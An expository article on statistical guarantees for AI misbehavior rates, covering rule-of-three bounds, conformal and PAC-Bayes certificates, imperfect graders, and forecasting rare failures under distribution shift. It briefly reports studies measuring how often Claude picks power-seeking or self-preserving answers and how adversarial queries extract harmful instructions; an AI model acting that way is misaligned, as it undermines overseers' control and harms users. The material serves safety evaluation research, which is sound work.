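# Distribution-free and PAC-style guarantees on AI behavior, and why they fail under novel shifts

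## What a statistical guarantee about AI behavior asserts

A statistical guarantee about an AI system is an upper bound on how often the system misbehaves, computed from a graded sample of its behavior. The tester doesn't need to know how the system works inside. This makes such guarantees attractive for large language models, because most attempts to analyze these models directly fail due to their size. But the tester does need a reason to believe that the tested cases resemble the cases that will come up in use.

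As an example to use throughout, suppose a company runs a chat assistant. Its current model, the predecessor, has answered customers for two years, and the company has a long record of how often it went wrong. A new model, the successor, is ready to replace it. The company puts the successor through 3,000 conversations, a grader checks one reply in each, and every reply passes. The company now wants to announce, "With 95% confidence, the successor's misbehavior rate is below 0.1%." The 3,000 clean conversations are just enough to support that claim, under conditions it doesn't state.

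### The misbehavior rate is an average

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as a function that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because the draws are random, a model with the same weights can give a harmless reply to a prompt on one run and a harmful reply on another.

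"The model" has to include the settings used to sample its responses, such as temperature, which controls how often unlikely tokens come up. Nazeri and colleagues sampled responses to one prompt and saw no harmful ones at temperature 0.7 but four at temperature 1.0.

Call everything the model receives before it acts the *situation*: the prompt, the conversation so far, the tools on offer and whatever those tools have returned. Write r(s) for the probability that the grader marks the model's response to situation s as a failure. If P is the probability law that produces situations, the *misbehavior rate* is the average

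R(P) = Σ P(s) · r(s),

where the sum runs over all situations. Suppose the assistant gets only two kinds of request. On coding questions it fails once in 10,000 times, on medical questions once in 500. If 95% of requests are about code, the rate is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.002, or about 0.02%.

The grader is part of the definition too. Nazeri and colleagues allow the grader to be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, and these will usually produce different rates for the same model. A bound on "misbehavior" therefore applies only to what the chosen grader flags.

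### Taking the sentence apart

The 0.1% is *epsilon* (ε), the claimed upper limit on the share of conversations that go wrong. The 95% is 1 − δ, where *delta* (δ) is the maximum probability, here 5%, that the test sample leads to a false claim. Statisticians call this a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ over the test sample, the failure rate is at most ε.

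The successor's rate R(P) is a fixed but unknown number. The test result is random, because the test could have drawn a different 3,000 situations or produced different responses to the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of randomness. He treats test questions as draws from an infinite, unobserved population, and splits each score into the model's average on that question plus noise from the particular answer. Asking the same questions again reduces only the noise. In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty is uniformly distributed, repetition removes at most two thirds of the variance, and the rest comes from the choice of questions.

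So the 95% is a success rate for the method. If many companies ran such tests, at most 5% of them would end up with a bound that is too low. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular successor's failure rate is within its bound. If a laboratory's models all failed 1% of the time, hardly any would get through 3,000 conversations without a failure, but every one that did would get a false certificate. The guarantee would still hold, because it covers all the tests, not only those without failures. To work out the probability for one model, the company would need some prior idea of how good its models tend to be.

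The announcement doesn't identify P, the distribution that supplied the 3,000 test situations. The bound applies to P, but readers will assume it applies to customers next month. If Q is the distribution of situations in actual use, the company wants a bound on R(Q) but has only bounded R(P).

Even ordinary benchmark scores are ambiguous in this way. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" (performance on the fixed list of questions) from "generalized accuracy" (performance across the wider universe of similar questions). Generalized accuracy needs wider error bars because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy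 but not in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to the benchmark's, which is far from covering whatever customers ask. In a list of open research questions, NIST also objects that people generalize some evaluation results beyond the test setting without justification.

### What "distribution-free" removes and what it keeps

Many of the methods in this field are called *distribution-free*. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains the term for conformal prediction, a technique that surrounds a model's prediction with a set of answers likely to contain the true one. The guarantee holds whatever distribution the data come from. The data need not follow a bell curve or meet a smoothness condition, the model may fit them terribly, and the result is valid at any sample size. These are real gains over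 older statistics, but the theorem still assumes that the distribution of future cases, Q, equals the distribution P of the calibration data, the labeled examples that set the size of the answer set.

A guarantee for deployment has to assume something about how far Q can differ from P. Suppose the successor fails every time in one odd situation, which has probability 1 in 2,000 under P, and never fails elsewhere. Then R(P) is 0.05%, and the announcement is true. But if Q consists entirely of that situation, R(Q) is 100%. No analysis of the 3,000 conversations can rule this out, because the change from P to Q happened outside the data.

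Careful users of these methods state which distribution their guarantee covers. *Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees* (2026), which is about choosing settings for running language models, limits its guarantee to the prompt distribution used for calibration, so an operator with different prompts has to calibrate again. Rudner and Toner (2024) write in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that conformal prediction's assumption of no shift often fails in practice and that the failure is often impossible to detect. The claim about detection seems too pessimistic for some changes, since a company knows when it gives its assistant a new tool, but it is fair for slow changes in what people ask.

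### Independence and exchangeability

"Same source" usually means that the data are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.): every item comes from one distribution, and no item carries information about another. The standard bound for 3,000 clean conversations relies on this. Independence is easy to lose. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage gets them all wrong. On DROP, one such benchmark, Miller found that the standard error was about three times as large when it accounted for this grouping as when it treated all questions as independent. Had the company taken 3,000 replies from 300 long conversations, it would have had much less evidence than 3,000 independent replies provide. The grader in the example therefore checks one reply per conversation.

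Conformal methods need a weaker assumption, called exchangeability. A sequence is *exchangeable* if shuffling it leaves its joint distribution unchanged, so that every order of the same items is equally likely. Suppose the company draws 3,000 conversations at random, without replacement, from a log of 100,000. The draws are not independent, since a conversation can't be drawn twice, but they are exchangeable because the same 3,000 conversations are equally likely to be drawn in any order.

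For infinite sequences, exchangeability is nearly equivalent to the assumption that items are drawn independently from one distribution. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) recounts de Finetti's theorem that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first picked a distribution at random and then drawn every item from it independently. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) therefore treats the two assumptions as equivalent in the infinite case.

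Now suppose the company gives the assistant a web-search tool on June 1. In a log of May and June conversations ordered by date, a June conversation has a good chance of containing search results and a May conversation has none. Swapping the two changes the joint distribution, so the sequence is not exchangeable. Shuffling the log before sampling partly fixes this, because a random half of the shuffled log supports a bound about the other half. But that bound does not cover July conversations, all of which will have the tool available.

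### How deployment can differ from the test

*Distribution shift* is any difference between P and Q. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on San Francisco roads and then used in a Boston winter. They add that engineers can manage a shift fairly easily if they anticipate it, but that they usually can't anticipate it. Two kinds of shift need separate treatment because they change different factors in the sum that defines the misbehavior rate.

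Under *covariate shift*, the mix of situations P(s) changes while the chance of failure r(s) in each stays the same. The assistant in the earlier example received 95% coding questions and had a misbehavior rate of about 0.02%. If a hospital chain signs up and medical questions grow to half of the traffic, the rate becomes 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.002, or just over 0.1%. This is more than five times the earlier rate, even though the model has not changed.

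Under *conditional shift*, r(s) itself changes. Suppose a parent asks for the dose of a common medicine for a small child, and the assistant gives the figure from the official guideline. The regulator then lowers the recommended dose. The next parent types the same words and gets the same answer, which the grader now marks as a failure. A situation includes everything the model receives, so a model with fixed weights and settings always has the same response probabilities in a given situation. Its r(s) can therefore change only if the grading standard changes.

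Replacing the model, by contrast, may change r(s) in every situation at once, so the predecessor's record, however long, is not a sample of the successor's behavior. The 3,000 conversations are such a sample, but if the company built them by replaying old logs, the earlier turns in each contain the predecessor's replies. Once the successor is live, the earlier turns will contain its own replies, and customers will react to those. The mix of situations then shifts even if the customers and their needs stay the same.

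How bad a covariate shift can get depends on the test distribution's *support*, the set of situations it can produce. *Overlap* holds when the test distribution could have produced every situation that deployment can produce. Suppose one test conversation in 10,000 is in Welsh, and a contract with a Welsh council raises the share to one in ten. Overlap holds, and data on Welsh conversations is obtainable in principle, though a sample of 3,000 would contain none about three times out of four. If the company instead lets a text-only assistant accept photographs, overlap fails, because no sample from the old distribution, however large, could include a photograph. A situation outside the support is *novel* in the strict sense, not merely rare.

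### Averages, single situations and proofs

An average failure rate of 0.1% could mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure in every situation, or certain failure in one situation out of a thousand. A bound on the average does limit how common the bad situations are. If the average is at most ε, then situations with a failure chance of t or more make up at most ε/t of the total. With ε at 0.1%, the successor can fail half the time or more in at most 0.2% of situations. But a customer whose work consists of such situations would still see it fail at least half the time, and an attacker can seek those situations out.

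Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much risk can go undetected in single situations. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its single most predictable response, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when they sampled 10,000 responses to each request. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude.

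Angell and colleagues criticize evaluations that take one or a few responses per prompt. They are right if the goal is to learn which situations are dangerous. But one response per situation is sound for estimating the average failure rate, as long as the tester samples it the way the deployed model will, because random variation in the responses averages out over many situations. Whether that average is acceptable also depends on the number of queries. Angell and colleagues note that a one-in-a-million chance of failure, at a million queries a day, means about one harmful output daily. At the same volume, a 0.1% chance would mean about a thousand.

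A guarantee about *every* situation would put an upper bound on r(s) for all s. Sampling situations cannot provide this in general, because the sample may miss the worst one. It requires a proof based on the model's code or weights, which does not depend on a random sample. Such proofs exist for some neural networks. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the established tools prove a property for all inputs of a specified kind, but only for networks whose output is determined by their input, which excludes language models that draw their responses at random.

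Their own program, BEAVER, handles the randomness one prompt at a time. It builds a tree of possible responses, reads the probability of each branch from the model, and always extends the most probable unfinished one. Suppose that at some point 70% of the probability lies on finished responses that pass the grader, 5% on finished responses that fail, and 25% on branches it has not resolved. Then the chance of a passing response is certainly between 70% and 95%. There is no δ in that statement. (Nazeri and colleagues also prove bounds for single prompts, but only lower bounds on harm, so, as Wadhwa and colleagues object, their method can show that a model is unsafe and never that it is safe.)

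BEAVER's results hold only for the exact weights, the prompts examined, the chosen grader, temperature 1 and a maximum response length, which in the experiments was 16 or 32 tokens, a sentence or two. To make a claim about a whole population of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues returned to sampling. They drew 300 prompts from a distribution of adversarial prompts designed to extract private email addresses, and concluded with 95% confidence that, for each of five models, at least 42% of that distribution gave a leak more than 10% of the time. This claim again has a δ and depends on a distribution that somebody chose. If the company could compute r(s) exactly for each of its 3,000 test situations, it would remove the error that comes from sampling the successor's replies, but it would learn nothing about whether those situations resemble the ones its customers will bring.

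## Bounding how often a fixed model misbehaves

The 0.1% in the company's announcement comes from a short calculation. Suppose the successor's true misbehavior rate is p. One conversation passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent conversations all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The company looks for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

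(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, rounded up. With n = 3,000 the limit is 0.0998%. If the successor's true rate were higher, a clean run would have less than a 5% chance of occurring, which is why the confidence level is 95%.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says its origin is unknown and dates its first discussion in medical journals to 1975. Drug companies use it, under regulatory requirements, to bound the rate of side effects that never appeared in a trial. The 3 is for 95% confidence. For other levels, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a more general formula, equivalent to replacing 0.05 with the chosen δ. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n, or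 0.15% for 3,000 conversations.

### What a clean run leaves open

If the assistant handles 10 million conversations a year, a failure rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures, and the clean test is compatible with that rate. The company would need about 3 million clean conversations to claim a rate below one in a million. Methods that extrapolate from more common failures to rarer ones need fewer conversations, but they rely on additional assumptions.

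The test is also hard to pass. A successor that fails 0.05% of the time, half the limit, gets through 3,000 conversations without a failure only 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it needs a true failure rate of about 0.0017%, nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

The rule also works for subgroups, with n as the size of the subgroup. If 5% of the test conversations, or 150, are about medicine, the limit for those conversations is 3/150, or 2%. A hospital would care more about that limit than about the 0.1% for all conversations.

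### Counting failures

Most real tests turn up some failures. Clopper and Pearson worked out the general method in 1934. If x of n conversations failed, the upper limit is the rate p at which x or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k) = 0.05, summing over k from 0 to x.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k conversations out of n. When x = 0, only the term (1 − p)^n remains, which is the earlier formula. Clopper and Pearson's full interval also has a lower limit, so it splits the 5% between the two ends. Its upper limit after a clean run is therefore 3.7/n instead of 3/n, and anyone comparing two published bounds should check which version each uses.

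*Hoeffding's inequality* is a cruder tool that turns up in many certification proposals. It adds a fixed margin to the observed failure rate:

R(P) ≤ observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For 3,000 conversations at 95% confidence the margin is 2.23 percentage points, however many of them failed.

| Failures in 3,000 | Observed rate | Clopper-Pearson upper limit | Hoeffding upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
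| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 2.23% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 2.27% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | 2.33% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% | 2.57% |
| 30 | 1.00% | 1.35% | 3.23% |
| 300 | 10.0% | 10.9% | 12.2% |

Hoeffding's margin is wide enough to cover a model that fails half the time, which is when pass/fail results vary most. This makes it much wider than necessary when failures are rare. To prove a failure rate below 0.1% from a test with no failures, Hoeffding's bound requires about 1.5 million conversations, while the exact method requires 3,000.

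Hoeffding, however, covers any score between 0 and 1, such as a severity rating, whereas Clopper-Pearson handles only pass or fail. A better option for such scores is an inequality based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. This inequality gives 1.5% for 30 failures, and when there are no failures it gives exactly the zero-failure limit.

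The company also has to fix n, the number of test conversations, in advance. Suppose it plans 3,000 conversations but sees one failure, so it continues to 4,750 hoping for no more failures, because one failure in 4,750 also gives a limit of 0.1%. A model that fails exactly 0.1% of the time then gets its certificate 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Nazeri and colleagues apply the Clopper-Pearson interval to one prompt at a time. The n trials are repeated responses to that prompt, and p is the probability that a response is harmful. With each run limited to 1,000 generated tokens, sampling found no harmful responses in any of the runs they tabulate, and the upper limits on p ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%. These limits are high because very few responses fit in 1,000 tokens. By the two-sided formula, 28.4% corresponds to about 11 harmless responses and 3.8% to about 95.

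Nazeri and colleagues' own method raises the lower limit instead. Like BEAVER, it searches a tree of responses, but it guides the search with a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful text from harmless text. It then adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. A poorly chosen direction slows the search but can't make the total wrong. The totals never got much above one in a million. For one request to Llama 3.2 3B Instruct at temperature 1.0, the chance of harm lies between four in ten million and one in twenty. That range is huge, and it covers only a single prompt. Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions over prompts to future work.

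### Comparing the successor with the predecessor

The company may care less about the successor's exact failure rate than about whether it is higher than the predecessor's. It can test this efficiently by giving both models the same n prompts. Let b be the number of prompts where only the successor fails, and c the number where only the predecessor fails. Prompts where both fail raise both rates equally, so the estimated difference is (b − c)/n.

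To bound the true difference, the company can take a 97.5% upper limit on the true share of prompts of the kind counted in b and subtract a 97.5% lower limit on the share of the kind counted in c. Each limit is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so the bound holds with 95% confidence.

Pairing helps only to the extent that the two models fail on the same prompts. Suppose each model fails on 30 of 3,000 prompts. If they share 25 of these failures, then b and c are both 5, and the successor's failure rate exceeds the predecessor's by at most a third of a percentage point. If they share none, b and c are both 30, and the limit rises to three quarters of a percentage point, which is no better than comparing two separate intervals.

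The observed failure rates are 1% in both cases, but in the second case the successor fails on 30 prompts that the predecessor handled correctly. Customers who had learned to double-check the predecessor's weak spots now encounter failures on the kinds of prompts they had trusted it to handle.

Researchers call a change from right to wrong a *negative flip*, but they calculate its rate in different ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of flips by the number of test items. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the number of items the old model got right, which doubles the rate if the old model was right half the time.

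Negative flips can be common even when the new model is better on average. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that negative flip rates in language model updates can exceed 60%, and that flips were more common when the overall gain was smaller. Some of this comes from the measure, because dialogue summaries are scored on a continuous scale and even a slight drop counts as a flip.

Flips can also happen by chance. If both models fail on a given prompt 10% of the time, a single run of each will show a negative flip 9% of the time, even though nothing has changed. *No Universal Signal* avoids this by making the models' answers reproducible. A company that samples its responses would need several runs per prompt to identify the prompts that really got worse, though the bound on the average difference holds with one run.

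### When the data also chose the model

All these limits assume that the company chose the model before seeing the test data. Suppose instead that it has 20 candidate versions, each failing exactly 0.1% of the time, and tests each on a separate set of 3,000 conversations. Each version has a 5% chance of passing with no failures, so there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass, and the company will release a version that passed.

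The *union bound* repairs this. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. With K candidates, the company can allow each an error probability of δ/K, and then all K limits hold together with confidence 1 − δ, whichever candidate it picks and for whatever reason. After a clean run the limit becomes ln(K/δ)/n. For 20 candidates that is 0.2% instead of 0.1%, or 6,000 conversations instead of 3,000. Because the cost grows with the logarithm of K, even 1,000 candidates need only about 9,900. (Picking a threshold on calibration data is a choice of the same kind, and conformal methods have their own way of paying for it.)

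The shares of δ need not be equal. Suppose the successor fails its test, and the company plans to keep patching it and testing it on fresh conversations until a version passes. The company can allow the first attempt δ/2, the second δ/4, the third δ/8 and so on, since these shares never add up to more than δ. A third attempt with no failures then supports a limit of 0.17%. The conversations have to be fresh because a patch written to fix the failures in the old sample will pass that sample whatever it does elsewhere.

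Training is a much larger choice of this kind. A model with a billion 16-bit weights is one of 2^(16 billion) candidates, and an equal split would need about 11 trillion clean conversations to support a limit of 0.1%. Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) founded PAC learning, the study of when an algorithm can use examples to pick a rule that probably has a low error rate. Instead of an equal split, simple candidates can get larger shares. A candidate that takes L bits to write down can have a share of 2^(−L), provided no candidate's code is the beginning of another's. After a clean run of n conversations, each bit then adds ln 2/n to the limit, or 0.023 percentage points when n is 3,000.

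*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend this to models picked at random. Before seeing the data, the tester spreads a total weight of 1 over all candidates; call this the prior, π. After seeing the data, the tester chooses any distribution ρ from which to draw the model. A classic version, due to McAllester, bounds the average error rate under ρ:

R(ρ) ≤ observed error + √[(KL(ρ‖π) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)) / 2n].

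The term KL(ρ‖π) measures how far ρ, the distribution the tester chooses after seeing the data, is from the prior π. If the tester always uses one candidate h, the term equals ln(1/π(h)), which is larger when the prior gives h less weight. The rest of the bound is close to Hoeffding's margin.

### Certificates for judges

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply this to guardrail models such as Llama Guard, which read prompts and responses and decide whether they are safe. They keep the guardrail model frozen and train a tiny add-on to it. In the smallest setting for the version of Llama Guard with 8 billion parameters, the add-on's weights and scaling factor take 80 bits, and writing down the length of the description takes 11 more. In McAllester's formula this costs about 21 percentage points with 792 labeled examples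 and about 1 point with 300,567. Lamb and colleagues use a slightly tighter formula. For five judges on four public benchmarks, their best add-on gave these results at 95% confidence:

| Benchmark | Labeled examples | Certified limit on the judge's error rate | Error rate on separate test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% |
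| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% |

"Tight" in the paper's title means that the certified limits are close to the measured error, as they are on BeaverTails. The judges can still be inaccurate, since even the best certificate in the table allows a judge to be wrong about one time in six. The small add-ons are also less accurate than LoRA, a standard kind of add-on, whose error rate on BeaverTails was 2.1 to 6.7 points lower. But LoRA's description ran to at least 800,000 bits, and the certified limit on its error rate was 100%.

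PAC-Bayes has the advantage of using the same examples for training and certification, but this matters little if labels are plentiful. Lamb and colleagues found that ordinary limits from held-out data became tighter than their certificates once they held out about 10% of the examples on the two small benchmarks and 1% on Aegis. For a successor that has finished training, the company is better off collecting 3,000 fresh conversations and using the exact method.

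The guarantee also requires that the frozen judge never trained on the certification examples. Lamb and colleagues write that they are not aware of any such overlap, but the benchmarks are public, so overlap is possible. The company's test conversations must also be kept out of the successor's training data.

The certificates hold only while the generator (the model whose responses the judge reads), its sampling settings, its system prompt and the distribution of prompts all stay fixed. On BeaverTails the generator was Alpaca-7B. On Egida it was a mixture of ten models, and the certificate covers the mixture but not any individual model. If the company certifies a judge on the predecessor's replies, the certificate no longer applies once the company switches to the successor. If the judge stays the same, a new certificate requires a single pass over labeled replies from the successor.

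### Failures the grader misses

A judge can meet a tight bound on its overall error rate and still miss every failure. If fewer than 1% of replies are harmful, a judge that passes everything is wrong less than 1% of the time. Missed failures invalidate the zero-failure bound. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of clinical trials that report no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and the same question applies when a judge finds no failures.

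Suppose the company's grader misses half of all failures and raises no false alarms. If a successor fails 0.1% of the time, the grader records failures only 0.05% of the time, and the successor's chance of a clean run rises from 5% to 22%. The company still announces 95% confidence, but its procedure can be wrong more than four times as often as that allows. With this grader, 3,000 clean grades support an upper limit of 0.2% on the failure rate.

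To make this correction, the company needs people to check how much the grader misses. Suppose people confirm 200 failures and the grader catches 100 of them. The 97.5% lower limit on its catch rate, or *sensitivity*, is 43%. If the grader flags none of 3,000 conversations, the 97.5% upper limit on the flagged rate is 0.123%. Since the flagged rate is at least the true rate times the sensitivity, the true rate is at most 0.123%/0.43, or about 0.29%, with 95% confidence. To lower that bound to 0.1%, the company would need about 8,600 conversations with none flagged.

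Finding the 200 failures is difficult. At a rate of 0.1%, people would have to read about 200,000 ordinary conversations. In practice, testers would have to provoke failures with hostile prompts and assume that the grader catches natural failures as often as provoked ones. This again assumes that two sources of data are alike. Rereading a random sample of passed conversations avoids that assumption, but finding no failures in 300 of them only supports a limit of 1%. False alarms are a smaller problem when failures are rare, because a person can read all the flagged replies. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of good replies will flag about 30 in 3,000.

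For more common failures, several groups have developed corrections for the judge's errors that use a random audited sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's sensitivity and its *specificity* (the share of negative cases it gets right) from answers that people have also labeled, corrects the reported rate, and widens the confidence interval to reflect uncertainty from both the human-labeled and judge-graded samples. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same information to set a pass mark for the larger test graded only by the judge. They make the mark stricter to allow for uncertainty about the judge, and prove that the chance of falsely certifying a model stays within the stated limit at any sample size. Both approaches depend on the human labels being correct.

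*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares these corrections on 1,000 random splits of real evaluation data, using 90% confidence intervals. Intervals based on uncorrected judge scores contained the true value almost every time when the judge's errors happened to cancel, but never when its bias was substantial. Intervals from the classic correction, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, always contained the true value but were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, so they ruled out almost nothing. Adding the average gap between judge and human labels to the judge's average gave intervals about half as wide. The company should also repeat the audit on the successor's replies, because a grader that caught the predecessor's mistakes may miss new ones.

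### A certificate for regulators

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that regulators should adopt bounds of this kind. They say that no major framework, including the EU's AI Act, quantifies acceptable risk or provides a technical way to check it. In their scheme, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and declares the *input domain*, the range of inputs and disturbances that the certificate will cover. The developer then tests the system by sampling, without having to reveal its weights. Separating these stages is a merit because the developer shouldn't decide how many failures society accepts.

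The statistics in the second stage are weaker than the paper's language suggests. The test takes an input that the network classifies correctly, makes many randomly disturbed copies, and records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer for each copy. It then fits a bell curve to these scores and uses the curve to estimate the chance of an error. A second program averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl call notoriously conservative.

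The method assumes that scores follow a bell curve, so it is not distribution-free. Levy and Perl acknowledge that when a language model is tested with typing errors, the scores often fail the check for a bell curve and the formal guarantee no longer holds. In one such case the estimates still came within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but their worked example, a car's automatic braking system, has a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours, and 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

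Sampling could not close the gap either. By Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10^18 images. Counting failures directly would require 4.6 billion trials without a failure. The units also don't match, because the limit is per hour and the test gives a probability per disturbed image. The test starts from images that the network already gets right, so it doesn't count pedestrians the network misses in perfect conditions. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and report no measured certificate for it.

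Levy and Perl's restriction to a declared domain is sound, and it would improve most published claims about AI systems. The certificate doesn't cover inputs outside the domain, and they exclude events that the model has never encountered. If the system or its domain changes materially, the developer has to test again, so a certificate for one model doesn't cover its successor. The authority also has to determine how often each condition in the domain occurs. In the braking example, the total risk weights glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise by how often a car encounters them, so a carmaker that starts selling in a sunnier country would need new weights.

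## Failures and kinds of situation too rare for the test sample

A test of n conversations can't put the 95% upper limit on a model's failure rate below about 3/n, even if the model never fails. This can make even a simple comparison between two models difficult. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to write safer code for comparing secret tokens. The original and fine-tuned models typically had no failures in 2,000 runs each, too few to tell whether the fine-tuning had helped. Finding out by counting failures took a few hundred thousand runs.

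If customers' conversations follow the test distribution exactly (P = Q), a company can estimate failure rates well below 3/n, but only by assuming something about how failures too rare to appear in the test sample relate to what it does observe there.

### Extrapolating to the worst prompt

A single passing response doesn't show how likely the same query was to produce a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behavior. This is the same quantity as r(s). A test may produce no harmful responses even though some of its queries have elicitation probabilities of one in a million and others of one in a hundred million. The paper uses this spread to forecast the highest elicitation probability among the queries in a much larger deployment.

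They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line by least squares:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

For a deployment of n queries, they find the score where the line gives a share of 1/n and convert it back into a probability.

On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by the same factor. Suppose the company measures 1,000 queries, and the line puts the probabilities for the top 1% of queries above 10^(−8) and those for the top 0.1% above 10^(−6). The exponent shrinks from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, so the worst probability should be near 10^(−4.5), or 1 in 32,000, among 10,000 queries and near 10^(−3.4), or about 1 in 2,400, among 100,000.

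The straight line is an assumption. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest of many independent draws follows one of three families of curves. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to the *Gumbel* family, whose tail is a straight line on this plot, and that the ten highest test scores already lie in the tail. They expect a Gumbel tail by analogy with scaling laws for training, in which a model's loss falls along a predictable curve as computing power grows. This is a reasonable guess, but it has not been proved for language models.

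It's easy to construct a case where the guess fails. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the successor misbehave. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing the phrase. If it does, the ten highest scores won't reflect the phrase, and the forecast will be far too low. The 3/n limit, which is 0.3% here, still holds.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract instructions. They computed the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku or either model's base version would answer with one particular harmful sentence. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they used a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than only the highest.

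The straight line came within a factor of ten of the true worst probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Its average error was 1.7 powers of ten (2.4 for the log-normal method), so the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by a factor of more than a thousand on average. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. This is a big improvement, but a 95% upper limit can be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the forecasts and leave them to later work.

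They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions as they varied its instructions. On single questions, the worst-case forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. On sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates the risk, because in summer many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply within a few meters, and readings taken above it don't reveal the drop.

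Another weakness is the use of one fixed sentence, since a model can give the same instructions in many other words. Jones and colleagues chose this approach because computing a sentence's probability takes much less compute than sampling responses. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 responses per query and checked for a keyword. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but at least one deployment query did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

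Angell and colleagues found a more efficient way to estimate the chance of any harmful answer, and used those estimates to predict the worst query in a larger set. Their predictions were accurate, but the test was easy. They wrote 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and split the resulting 7,725 queries at random, so nearly every request in the "unseen" set also appeared in the evaluation set with different wording.

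### Making failures common, then correcting for it

*Importance sampling* takes less compute. It draws samples from a different distribution under which failures are common, then reweights the results. Wu and Hilton (2024) first applied it to rare outputs of language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They did so because a change in the inputs, especially one chosen by an attacker, can make a very rare failure common.

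Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often random text makes small language models pick a particular next token. They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and ran the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs to learn the true values. Each method then got only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that trigger the token, did best.

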